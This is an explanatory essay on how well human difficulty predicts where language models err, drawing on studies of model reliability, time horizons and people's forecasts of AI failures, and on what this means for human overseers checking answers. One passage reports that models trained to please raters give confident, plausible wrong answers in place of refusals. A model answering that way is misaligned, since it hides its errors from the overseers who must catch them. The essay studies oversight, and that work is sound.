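In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were from OpenAI's GPT series (up to GPT-4), ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BigScience research project's BLOOM series. The researchers used five kinds of task and looked for a simple measure of how hard each item would seem to a person.

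| Task | Measure of difficulty | Example | Expected human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "efe" | 18% |
| Naming the largest city near a given city | How little known the given city is | Within 27 km of Toronto | 92% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | People's own ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond | 37% |
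| Editing or reformatting information | Length of the text and how much of it has to change | Extracting the domain from an email address | 39% |

The last column comes from a survey of people recruited online, most of them not experts. Zhou and colleagues used it to put all five measures on one scale, the percentage of people that the participants expected to fail. The ratings show what people think is hard, which is similar to the hunch an overseer relies on.

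Each model received every question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers in all. A program sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, or text that doesn't address the question.

Every model got fewer answers right as questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. People's expectations were therefore a useful guide to how often a model would succeed, but they did not identify a range of questions that was safe to leave unchecked. None of the LLaMA models got 60 per cent of answers right, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

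Some of the "easy" items may not have been very easy. All three of the paper's example questions about cities have difficulty ratings above 90 per cent. The researchers split each task into equal groups by difficulty relative to that task, so even the easiest group could contain hard items. The lack of a safe range is more striking for anagrams, where the easiest items had only three letters.

The models also became less likely to avoid questions. Early models often produced text that plainly didn't answer the question. Later ones, which developers had trained to follow instructions and often to please human raters, usually gave a plausible answer even when they couldn't give a correct one. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models also generally didn't avoid hard questions much more than easy ones. With fewer refusals, an overseer has less help finding the questions that need attention.

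The later models gave more consistent answers when the wording of the prompt changed, but some wordings that worked well on hard items produced more errors on easy ones. A user who tests a few phrasings on difficult questions and keeps the best one could therefore do worse on easier ones.

### Difficulty concordance

Zhou and colleagues wanted a measure of how far a model's errors fall on the items people expect to be hard, which they call difficulty concordance. A correlation would not do. Suppose two models answer a hundred questions at each of five levels of difficulty:

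| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradual model | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Both models are right 60 per cent of the time. The gradual model has the stronger rank correlation between difficulty and success (−1, against −0.87 for the stepped model), yet the stepped model is far easier to supervise. An overseer who checks levels 4 and 5 will catch all 200 of the stepped model's errors, but only 110 of the gradual model's 200.

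Difficulty concordance rewards the step. Roughly speaking, it takes the steepest slope at which success falls as difficulty rises, and converts it to a score between 0 and 100:

concordance = 100 × slope / (slope + 1)

A perfect step has an infinite slope and scores 100. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often than models without that training but scored lower on this measure. They solved more of the hard items while still making mistakes on easy ones, so their remaining errors were more spread out across levels of difficulty.

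### What the reviewers accepted

A model's wrong answer to an easy question does little harm if the reader notices the error. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is false acceptance, where a reviewer judges a wrong answer to be correct.

False acceptance was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are easy to check. Anyone can confirm that "acknowledgements" uses the letters of "elmtweoascnednkg", even though participants in the first study expected 97 per cent of people to fail to find it. But a reviewer who doesn't know the answer to a question about cities can't easily tell whether a given answer is right. An overseer therefore needs to consider separately how hard a question is to answer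 and how hard the answer is to check.

Reviewers also didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though they could recognise hard questions and the models made more errors on them. Most of the reviewers were not experts, so the result may exaggerate how often specialists would accept wrong answers in their own field.

### Fewer errors, in much the same places

Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use tools, and their newest model dates from 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on current models, but *The Shared Word* tests several generations of models on Dutch puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to one word. For example, a football coach, an egg liqueur and a lawyer all point to "advocaat". Three people tried each puzzle. The table shows each model's accuracy on puzzles grouped by how many of those people solved them, followed by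 the share of the model's errors that fell on the 43 puzzles nobody solved.

| Model | No one solved it (43) | One did (47) | Two did (53) | All three did (57) | Share of errors on the 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 33% | 42% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 45% | 63% | 78% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 47% | 64% | 76% | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 73% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 53% |

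On the easiest puzzles, the error rate fell from 22 per cent for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Sol's errors are also more concentrated in the hardest puzzles. An overseer who checked only the 43 hardest, about a fifth of the total, would catch over half of Sol's errors and about a third of GPT-4o's.

How hard people found the puzzles separated right from wrong answers about equally well for GPT-4o and Sol. For both models, the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about eight times higher on the puzzles everyone solved than on those no one did. For Sol, this was true with or without reasoning. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that Sol's profile is more like people's. Its errors were more concentrated on the harder puzzles because there were fewer of them, and those that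 disappeared came disproportionately from the easier puzzles.

Human difficulty is therefore a better guide to where the remaining errors are, even though Sol is usually right on the hardest puzzles too. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 22 errors and three people per puzzle.

People and models also failed differently. The researchers first marked 79 answers wrong for the best person who tried all the puzzles, and 47 of those were blank. In one run, Sol had 28 answers marked wrong. Seven were blank because it had run out of tokens, and three turned out to be acceptable. An overseer might approve the other 18, which either fitted some of the clues or were the wrong form of the word.

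### Easy words that models miss

In the New York Times puzzle Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and try to find as many words as possible. Each word must have at least four letters and include one compulsory letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave 58 of these puzzles to five Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. They tested 39 configurations by varying how much the models could reason or write. They also knew what share of 10,000 human players had found each of the 2,710 answers.

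Models tended to miss the same words that people missed, but the correlation was weak. The rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.30 for four of the five Qwen models, 0.36 for the other, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku. Even the highest figure explains less than a fifth of the variation in ranks.

Some words were easy for people and nearly impossible for the models:

| Word | People who found it | Attempts in which models missed it |
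|---|---|---|
| data | 91% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| loll | 83% | 98% |

These miss rates are high partly because 30 of the 39 configurations used Qwen models, and the best of those found only 23 per cent of all words. A model that misses most words will miss most easy words too. But weak models can't account for the whole result. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations made 195 attempts at it, and about 12 succeeded. Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini made 45 of those attempts. Even if all 12 successes were theirs, they missed "data" in nearly three quarters of their attempts, although GPT-5-mini at its best found 68 per cent of all words.

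Tuck and Verma suggest that models assign a low probability to words with repeated letters and unusual patterns when no sentence leads up to them, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that regular players learn the words the puzzle uses often. "Data" came up five times in two months, and "toon" and "nana" four times each. Unlike the models, players could also consult a grid showing how many words remained for each first letter and length.

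Long words were harder for both people and models, but the effect was larger for models. People were only about 1.3 times as successful with four-letter words as with words of seven letters or more, while the ratio for models ranged from 1.5 to over 71. Someone judging by their own experience would greatly underestimate how hard long words are for a small model.

### Competition mathematics

On some material even the order of difficulty disappears. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, collected 360 problems from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, along with the scores that contestants had received. Experts had placed the problems at levels 7, 8 and 9 of a ten-point scale. Human scores followed these levels closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the accuracy of six language models stayed about the same from one level to the next. (On a set of school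 mathematics items, ChatGPT's success was likewise unrelated to how hard people found them.)

A trend is hard to detect across only three neighbouring difficulty levels, though people's results showed one. On two collections with a wider range of problems, models made more errors at harder levels, but whether a model got a problem right explained only 13.5 per cent of the variation in difficulty level in one collection and 4.7 per cent in the other.

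The Putnam result has two weaknesses. Another language model marked the answers, and it agrees with human markers 86 per cent of the time, so marking errors could hide a modest trend. The six models tested were also small or old, and none was a reasoning model. The result is good evidence that human difficulty can fail to predict a model's errors near the limit of its ability, but it can't show how a current model's errors are distributed.

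### Exam questions that nearly every model solves

At the other extreme, models hardly ever fail, so human difficulty no longer helps predict their errors. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* used four sets of exam questions whose difficulty examiners had measured by testing them on students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. The researchers gave them to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and estimated each question's difficulty for models from how many answered it correctly.

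The correlation between how hard questions were for models and how hard they were for students was 0.13 on the medical exam and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the other three exams. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, more than 90 per cent of the models solved 70 per cent on the medical exam and between 22 and 32 per cent on the others. Medical students find such questions hard partly because they have so much to remember, which is less of a problem for a model.

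Nearly all the models solved three quarters of the medical questions, which left few differences in difficulty to compare. The low medical correlation therefore doesn't mean that the models' errors fell on questions students found easy. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, more than half the models got the same question wrong in never more than 1.3 per cent of cases. This is a much better record on easy items than Zhou and colleagues found, although the questions were different. It also doesn't rule out scattered errors, since several of the 21 models can get a question wrong while most get it right.

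### Asking a model what students find hard

A model may be able to predict what people find difficult even if it gets different questions wrong. Teachers and examiners would like such predictions because trying out new questions on students is slow and expensive, and an overseer might hope to use them to decide what to check. The same study therefore also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it.

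The estimates matched the student data poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Models that were better at solving the problems were not reliably better at estimating their difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. The models' ratings also clustered towards the easy end, so they expected students to do better than the students actually did.

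The models agreed more with each other than with the student data, and the more capable models agreed most. Their mistakes were therefore at least partly systematic, since random errors would have differed from model to model. Similar training text could explain this agreement, though the study did not look for the cause. Tuck and Verma found tentative evidence of the same pattern in Spelling Bee, where models' scores on whole puzzles had an average correlation of 0.46 with each other. That is higher than any model's correlation with people, but the human comparison used single words, which are noisier.

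When models agree in this way, an overseer gains less from asking a second one. If several models rate a question as easy, they may all be making the same mistake.

The researchers also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. These roles typically changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a model playing a weak student did about as well as it did without a role. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings across the roles helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to noise averaging out.

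The researchers then tested whether a model's ratings predicted its own errors. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model rated the first as harder 56 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-5 had the best result, at 67 per cent. The researchers conclude that models lack insight into their own limits, but the test is weak evidence for this because the models were rating difficulty for students, with the answer in front of them, and were not asked whether they would have got the question right. The test does show that an overseer can't find a model's mistakes by asking it which questions students would find hard.

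### Human working time as a scale

For longer pieces of work, such as writing a program, the most widely used scale of difficulty is how long the job takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

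chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is 50 per cent.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the leading models of late 2025 succeed at 50 per cent of tasks that take people about 2 hours and 80 per cent of tasks that take about 40 minutes. Those two points give a b of about 1.26, and the formula then predicts 20 per cent success on a six-hour task and just under 99 per cent on a four-minute one. The curve never reaches 100 per cent, so it predicts some chance of error at any task length. *BRIDGE* estimated the human times from models' results, so its figures aren't independent evidence that human time predicts success.

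When METR first tested it, the time a task took people was a good predictor of whether models would succeed. METR's March 2025 summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports that models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under 4 minutes, and less than 10 per cent of the time on those over about 4 hours. Soon afterwards OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, 110 minutes would have become about 13 hours by December 2026, and METR reports signs of faster growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

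*InteractiveWorld* (2026) found a similar decline without timing people. It measured the length of 120 tasks by the length of a reference solution, which excludes the extra steps of an attempt that goes wrong. Averaged over eight models, success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest. It fell in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task type. Its researchers point out that longer tasks may also need more searching or have stricter safety requirements, so length itself may not cause the failures.

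METR's tasks also came mostly from one area of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) names the range of tasks as an important limitation of the original result. A two-hour horizon for software doesn't mean that a model can do two-hour tasks in every job.

### Jobs of similar length and different kinds

Even within one company's research work, the kind of task can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. An agent here is a model that carries out a job over many steps, using software tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

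| Research tasks | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents' success rate fell by 11 percentage points with each doubling of the time a task took people. The difference between kinds of work was far larger. The agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and on 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

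Length could explain part of that gap if monitoring tasks tend to be short. But going from the shorter band to the longer one cut the agents' odds of success by only a little over a third. At that rate, it would take more than five doublings in length to get from 79 per cent down to 25, so the coding tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. It is much more likely that something about the code makes it hard for agents, regardless of how long it takes a person.

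When an overseer at such a company knows nothing else about a task, its length is a reasonable first guide. Records of how a model does on each kind of work are a better guide once they exist. The human times and success rates in these bands are estimates, but errors in them would have to be very large to reverse the comparison.

### How quickly a profile can change

Records of past failures go out of date, though, sometimes within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. This was the reverse of the result on the medical exam. Anyone deciding where to trust a model that spring would have been right to keep it away from such problems.

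In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Even the lower score means that most of this weakness had gone in eight months.

The model was the same in both setups, but its scores differed by almost 30 points. OpenAI had already found that two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, on this test: one kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed the record of what had happened so far. What a model finds hard therefore depends partly on the software around it. An overseer who has learned where a model fails in one product may have to learn this again when the same model runs in another.

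## How people predict where a model will fail

An overseer with a new model, or a familiar one in new software, has no record of its failures and has to guess where it will fail from what people find hard and the few answers already seen. In experiments, people largely judge AI systems by what they know about human ability, even where this misleads them. It is less certain how much a single embarrassing mistake puts people off using a system, or how well they learn from practice.

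### How much one failure should count

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) models human projection mathematically. In the model, people judge one another by assuming that each person has a single level of ability in a subject, that each problem has a level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. (Examiners make the same assumptions when they score standardised tests.) Projection means making the same calculation for an AI, using the problem's difficulty for humans.

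A formula that is common in test scoring shows what follows:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to have high ability (2) or low ability (0). An easy problem has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2. The table shows how a single result should change an observer's belief that the stranger has high ability from its starting value of 0.50.

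| Problem | High-ability failure rate | Low-ability failure rate | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 12% | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Hard | 50% | 88% | 0.36 | 0.81 |

A person of low ability is more than six times as likely as one of high ability to fail the easy problem, but less than twice as likely to fail the hard one. Failing the easy problem is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability.

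If human difficulty makes no difference to an AI, its failure on a problem people find easy should count the same as its failure on one they find hard. For example, if both problems have a difficulty of 0 for the AI, either failure should lower the belief to 0.19. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the AI will overreact to the failure on the easy problem and underreact to the failure on the hard one.

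Dreyfuss and Raux allow for partial projection:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). With λ at 0.5, failure on the easy task in the example lowers the belief to 0.15, and failure on the hard task lowers it to 0.27. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and adjust it using a vague impression of what the AI finds hard. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ becomes. Under this assumption, projection is a sensible use of poor information, and Dreyfuss and Raux choose not to call it an error. It works well when an AI's failures follow human difficulty, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on Dutch word puzzles.

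### Forecasts of ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with problems on which projection would mislead people. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82 per cent, while the average adult solved 67 per cent. The model failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

They then asked 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's results and 222 others to forecast a randomly chosen person's. Participants tried ten problems themselves, estimated the chance of a correct answer to each, and earned more for accurate estimates.

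| Problems | Forecast for a person | Forecast for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's approximate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Hardest | 30% | 65% | 80% |

People expected too few errors on the easy problems and too many on the hard ones. An overseer with these beliefs would mostly check the hard problems and catch no more errors than by checking at random.

For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, forecasts fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.66 points for people. Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general, which would make difficulty matter less, so the smaller drop does not necessarily mean that they projected only half of human difficulty onto it. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, forecasts for people fell by 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

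About 800 of the people judging ChatGPT also saw whether it had solved one problem, then revised their forecast for another. As the theory predicts, forecasts fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. But the effect for failures was small. The easy and hard problems it failed differed in difficulty by 68 points on average, and Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that this changed the size of the drop by about 5 points. For successes, a difference of 80 points changed the rise by about 13 points.

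One explanation they offer is that people also judge by similarity. All the problems in the revised forecasts were hard, so a failure on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant. This would partly offset the greater weight people give to failures on easy problems.

### All-or-nothing decisions

Projection can also affect which tasks people give to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a manager who assigns easy and hard tasks, knows how well people do on both, and projects fully. If the AI does better than people on one kind of task, the manager concludes that it has higher ability and must be better at the other kind too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a manager never settles on using the AI for only one kind, even when that would be best. The manager may also never use the AI, because a manager with a low opinion of it who doesn't try it never sees results that could correct that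 opinion.

In their next experiment, people solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. The best plan was to give the AI only the hard problems. But by the test-scoring formula, anyone who solves 66 per cent of the hard problems should solve about 96 per cent of the easy ones, so the manager would give the AI both kinds.

Seeing the AI's results on the easy problems might not correct the manager's mistake. The single level of ability that best fits the AI's results on both types of problem predicts that it will solve about 90 per cent of the easy ones and 42 per cent of the hard ones. Both rates are higher than people's, so the manager would still prefer the AI for everything. Someone who counted the AI's successes on each type would notice that people did better on the easy problems.

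In the experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. A coloured border marked each problem as easy or hard. At the end, participants chose whether the person or the AI should do a further batch of easy problems and a further batch of hard ones. For about half of them, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The others used an unnamed "black box".

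| Final choice | "Morgan" | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human-like presentation increases projection. This presentation also raised people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained after Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for this. The evidence that presentation affects whether people make the best choice is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the human-like presentation also increased full adoption, but the black box did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that these participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the two types of problem "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

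Even with "Morgan", more than half of the second sample made the best choice, which a manager who projected fully would not have done. Most people can apparently learn that an AI is better than people at one kind of task and worse at another, at least when tasks are clearly labelled by type and every answer is marked right or wrong.

### Do embarrassing errors put people off?

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether projection affects the use of a real product, a parenting chatbot called Dewey. It answers questions by finding the closest match in a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but the first mistake is more understandable because a person could more easily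 make it.

The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half the parents saw understandable mistakes and half saw strange ones, which other parents had rated equally useless. Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 per cent more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39 per cent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group and 3.3 per cent of the second used Dewey.

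Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their opinions of it differed because of the errors they saw. The results for later use are less certain because they come from only about 20 people. The experiment also varied how human-like the mistakes were, which is related to how hard people find a task but is not the same.

In an interview in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that developers could train models by penalising errors according to what people infer from them, instead of simply maximising the number of good answers. That would protect users' trust, but it would help an overseer only if the model deserved that trust.

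*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, found much less evidence that errors on easy tasks discourage people from using AI. In the study, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

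More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But the average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more.

The study does not rule out a modest effect, because its margin of error means the true difference could be as large as the 3-cent drop from one error to three. Participants' ratings of how useful they found AI did fall more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

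Anthis and colleagues suggest that it may matter how clearly users can see where a tool fails, rather than whether it fails where a person would. People still trust a calculator, for example, even though it can't hold a conversation. In their study, participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made both patterns of error fairly easy to spot. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could still expect it to draw complex ones. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one result before revising their forecasts, which wasn't enough to show a pattern.

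The two studies also measured different things, so the Microsoft results don't contradict the finding that people expect ChatGPT to fail on the problems they find hard. The bids in the Microsoft study reflect how much people want to use a tool, but an overseer needs to know which answers to check.

### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

People also have to decide whether a model's answer to one question is relevant to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements of this kind, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate.

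For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about whether it would answer the other correctly. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change a person's belief about another question 46 per cent of the time, and a right answer 32 per cent of the time. In a case much like the worked example above, BERT predicted that seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would hardly affect people's beliefs about its ability in chemistry, but that seeing a wrong answer would make them doubt that ability.

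These inferences matter because they influence which questions people give a model. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

performance = Σ (share of use that goes to a question × 1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

A standard test fixes the share of each kind of question in advance, so a model that gets more questions right always scores higher. When people choose the questions, those shares depend on what they believe about the model.

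Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, an accuracy of 67 per cent. The user is worse off with the second model, even though it is more capable, if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

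Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by measuring how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight models. They varied the penalty for trusting a wrong answer, which determines how confident a user must be before relying on the model. When a user needed to be only 50 per cent confident, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst (0.466). At 99 per cent, Alpaca scored best (0.392) and GPT-4 worst (0.379).

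This is probably because people see more right answers from a stronger model and generalise from them, which also makes them more confident about some questions it will get wrong. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

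The arithmetic example shows that a more capable model can do worse in use, but the evidence that GPT-4 did so is weak, because all eight scores for the most cautious user were within 0.013 of each other. Vafa and colleagues also calculated these scores from BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and assumed that a user had seen only one answer. An overseer who has seen hundreds might generalise better.

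### Learning from results

Experience should help most when people find out promptly whether each answer was right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people this feedback on 30 answers from a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that the next would be right.

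Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a standard method for updating beliefs, which treats a person's starting belief as a number of imaginary earlier results. A starting belief of 70 per cent with the weight of ten results counts as seven successes and three failures. One more failure makes it seven successes out of eleven, or 64 per cent. The researchers worked out the weight for most participants by asking what they would believe after one success or one failure. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the method implies, which in this example would leave them at 67 per cent.

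People also carried their trust in the assistant from one task to the next. Those who trusted it 10 points more at the end of one task started the next trusting it 3 to 4 points more. This would be reasonable if the assistant were about equally accurate across tasks, but its accuracy on grammar and picture questions differed by 60 points. An overseer who has just watched a model do well on one kind of work may start out too trusting on another.

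The slow average pace combines two different responses to feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3 per cent of the estimates did not change at all, while those that did change moved by about 95 per cent of the recommended amount. People were more likely to change an estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. The unchanged estimates may come from people who ignored the feedback, rounded their answers or thought the change too small to report.

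People in this experiment could learn how often the assistant failed at each task, but not which answers would be wrong, because the researchers placed the errors at random.

Telling people how accurate an AI is may also have little effect on how they use its advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received information about an AI's accuracy later estimated that accuracy better for one of its two types of recommendation, with an average error of 14.4 points, compared with 20.5 for participants without the information. But both groups revised their own judgements in much the same way in response to the AI's recommendations.

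### Teaching people a model's weak points

A more direct approach is to tell people what kinds of question a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. They then taught participants about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail.

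The effect depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. The study was also small, drew its participants from the researchers' own circle, and had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without being taught. Still, the large gain suggests that people can replace their sense of human difficulty with specific knowledge about a model.

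Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions in a 2023 experiment and found that teaching did not make people more accurate when they answered exam questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that recognising a likely failure is different from knowing the right answer. Someone who expects the model to be wrong may still accept its answer because they don't have a better one.

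Teaching also requires errors that fall into groups people can recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for such groups in school mathematics, using two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together contained 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, which is more capable, had only one, containing 11.2 per cent of its errors. (The researchers left out one skill on which accuracy was zero.) An overseer who learned GPT-4o's weak point perfectly would still have most of its errors left to find. A lower threshold would include more groups, but the overseer would have more to remember and would spend more time checking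 correct answers.

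## What mismatched difficulty does to human checking

An overseer who can predict where a model will fail still has to recognise the mistakes. If the model fails where people would, the overseer knows which answers to check, but those are the answers people are worst at judging.

### Fifty errors in a thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them easy for people and half hard, and gets 50 wrong. If the model finds the same questions hard as people do, 5 of the errors are on easy questions and 45 on hard ones. If what the model finds hard is unrelated to what people find hard, 25 errors fall in each half. A reviewer who reads a wrong answer notices the error 90 per cent of the time on an easy question and 50 per cent on a hard one. The table shows how many errors the reviewer would catch on average in each case.

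| Answers checked | Matched errors caught | Unmatched errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The hard half | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| A random half | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| The easy half | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| All of them | 27 | 35 |

A reviewer with time for only the 500 hard answers catches nearly twice as many errors if the model finds the same things hard as people do. A reviewer who checks every answer does better if the model and people find different things hard, because more of the errors are then easy to notice. A reviewer who checks the hard half first and then the easy half does better with matched difficulty until they have checked about 780 answers.

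Reviewers catch fewer errors when they wrongly assume that the model struggles with the same questions people do. A reviewer who checks the hard half of the questions for this reason catches 12.5 errors, fewer than by checking at random. Checking the easy half would have caught 22.5.

Even a full review leaves 23 of the matched model's errors undetected, compared with 15 of the unmatched model's. To be as safe after review, the matched model would have to make about a third fewer errors, or no more than about 33 in total.

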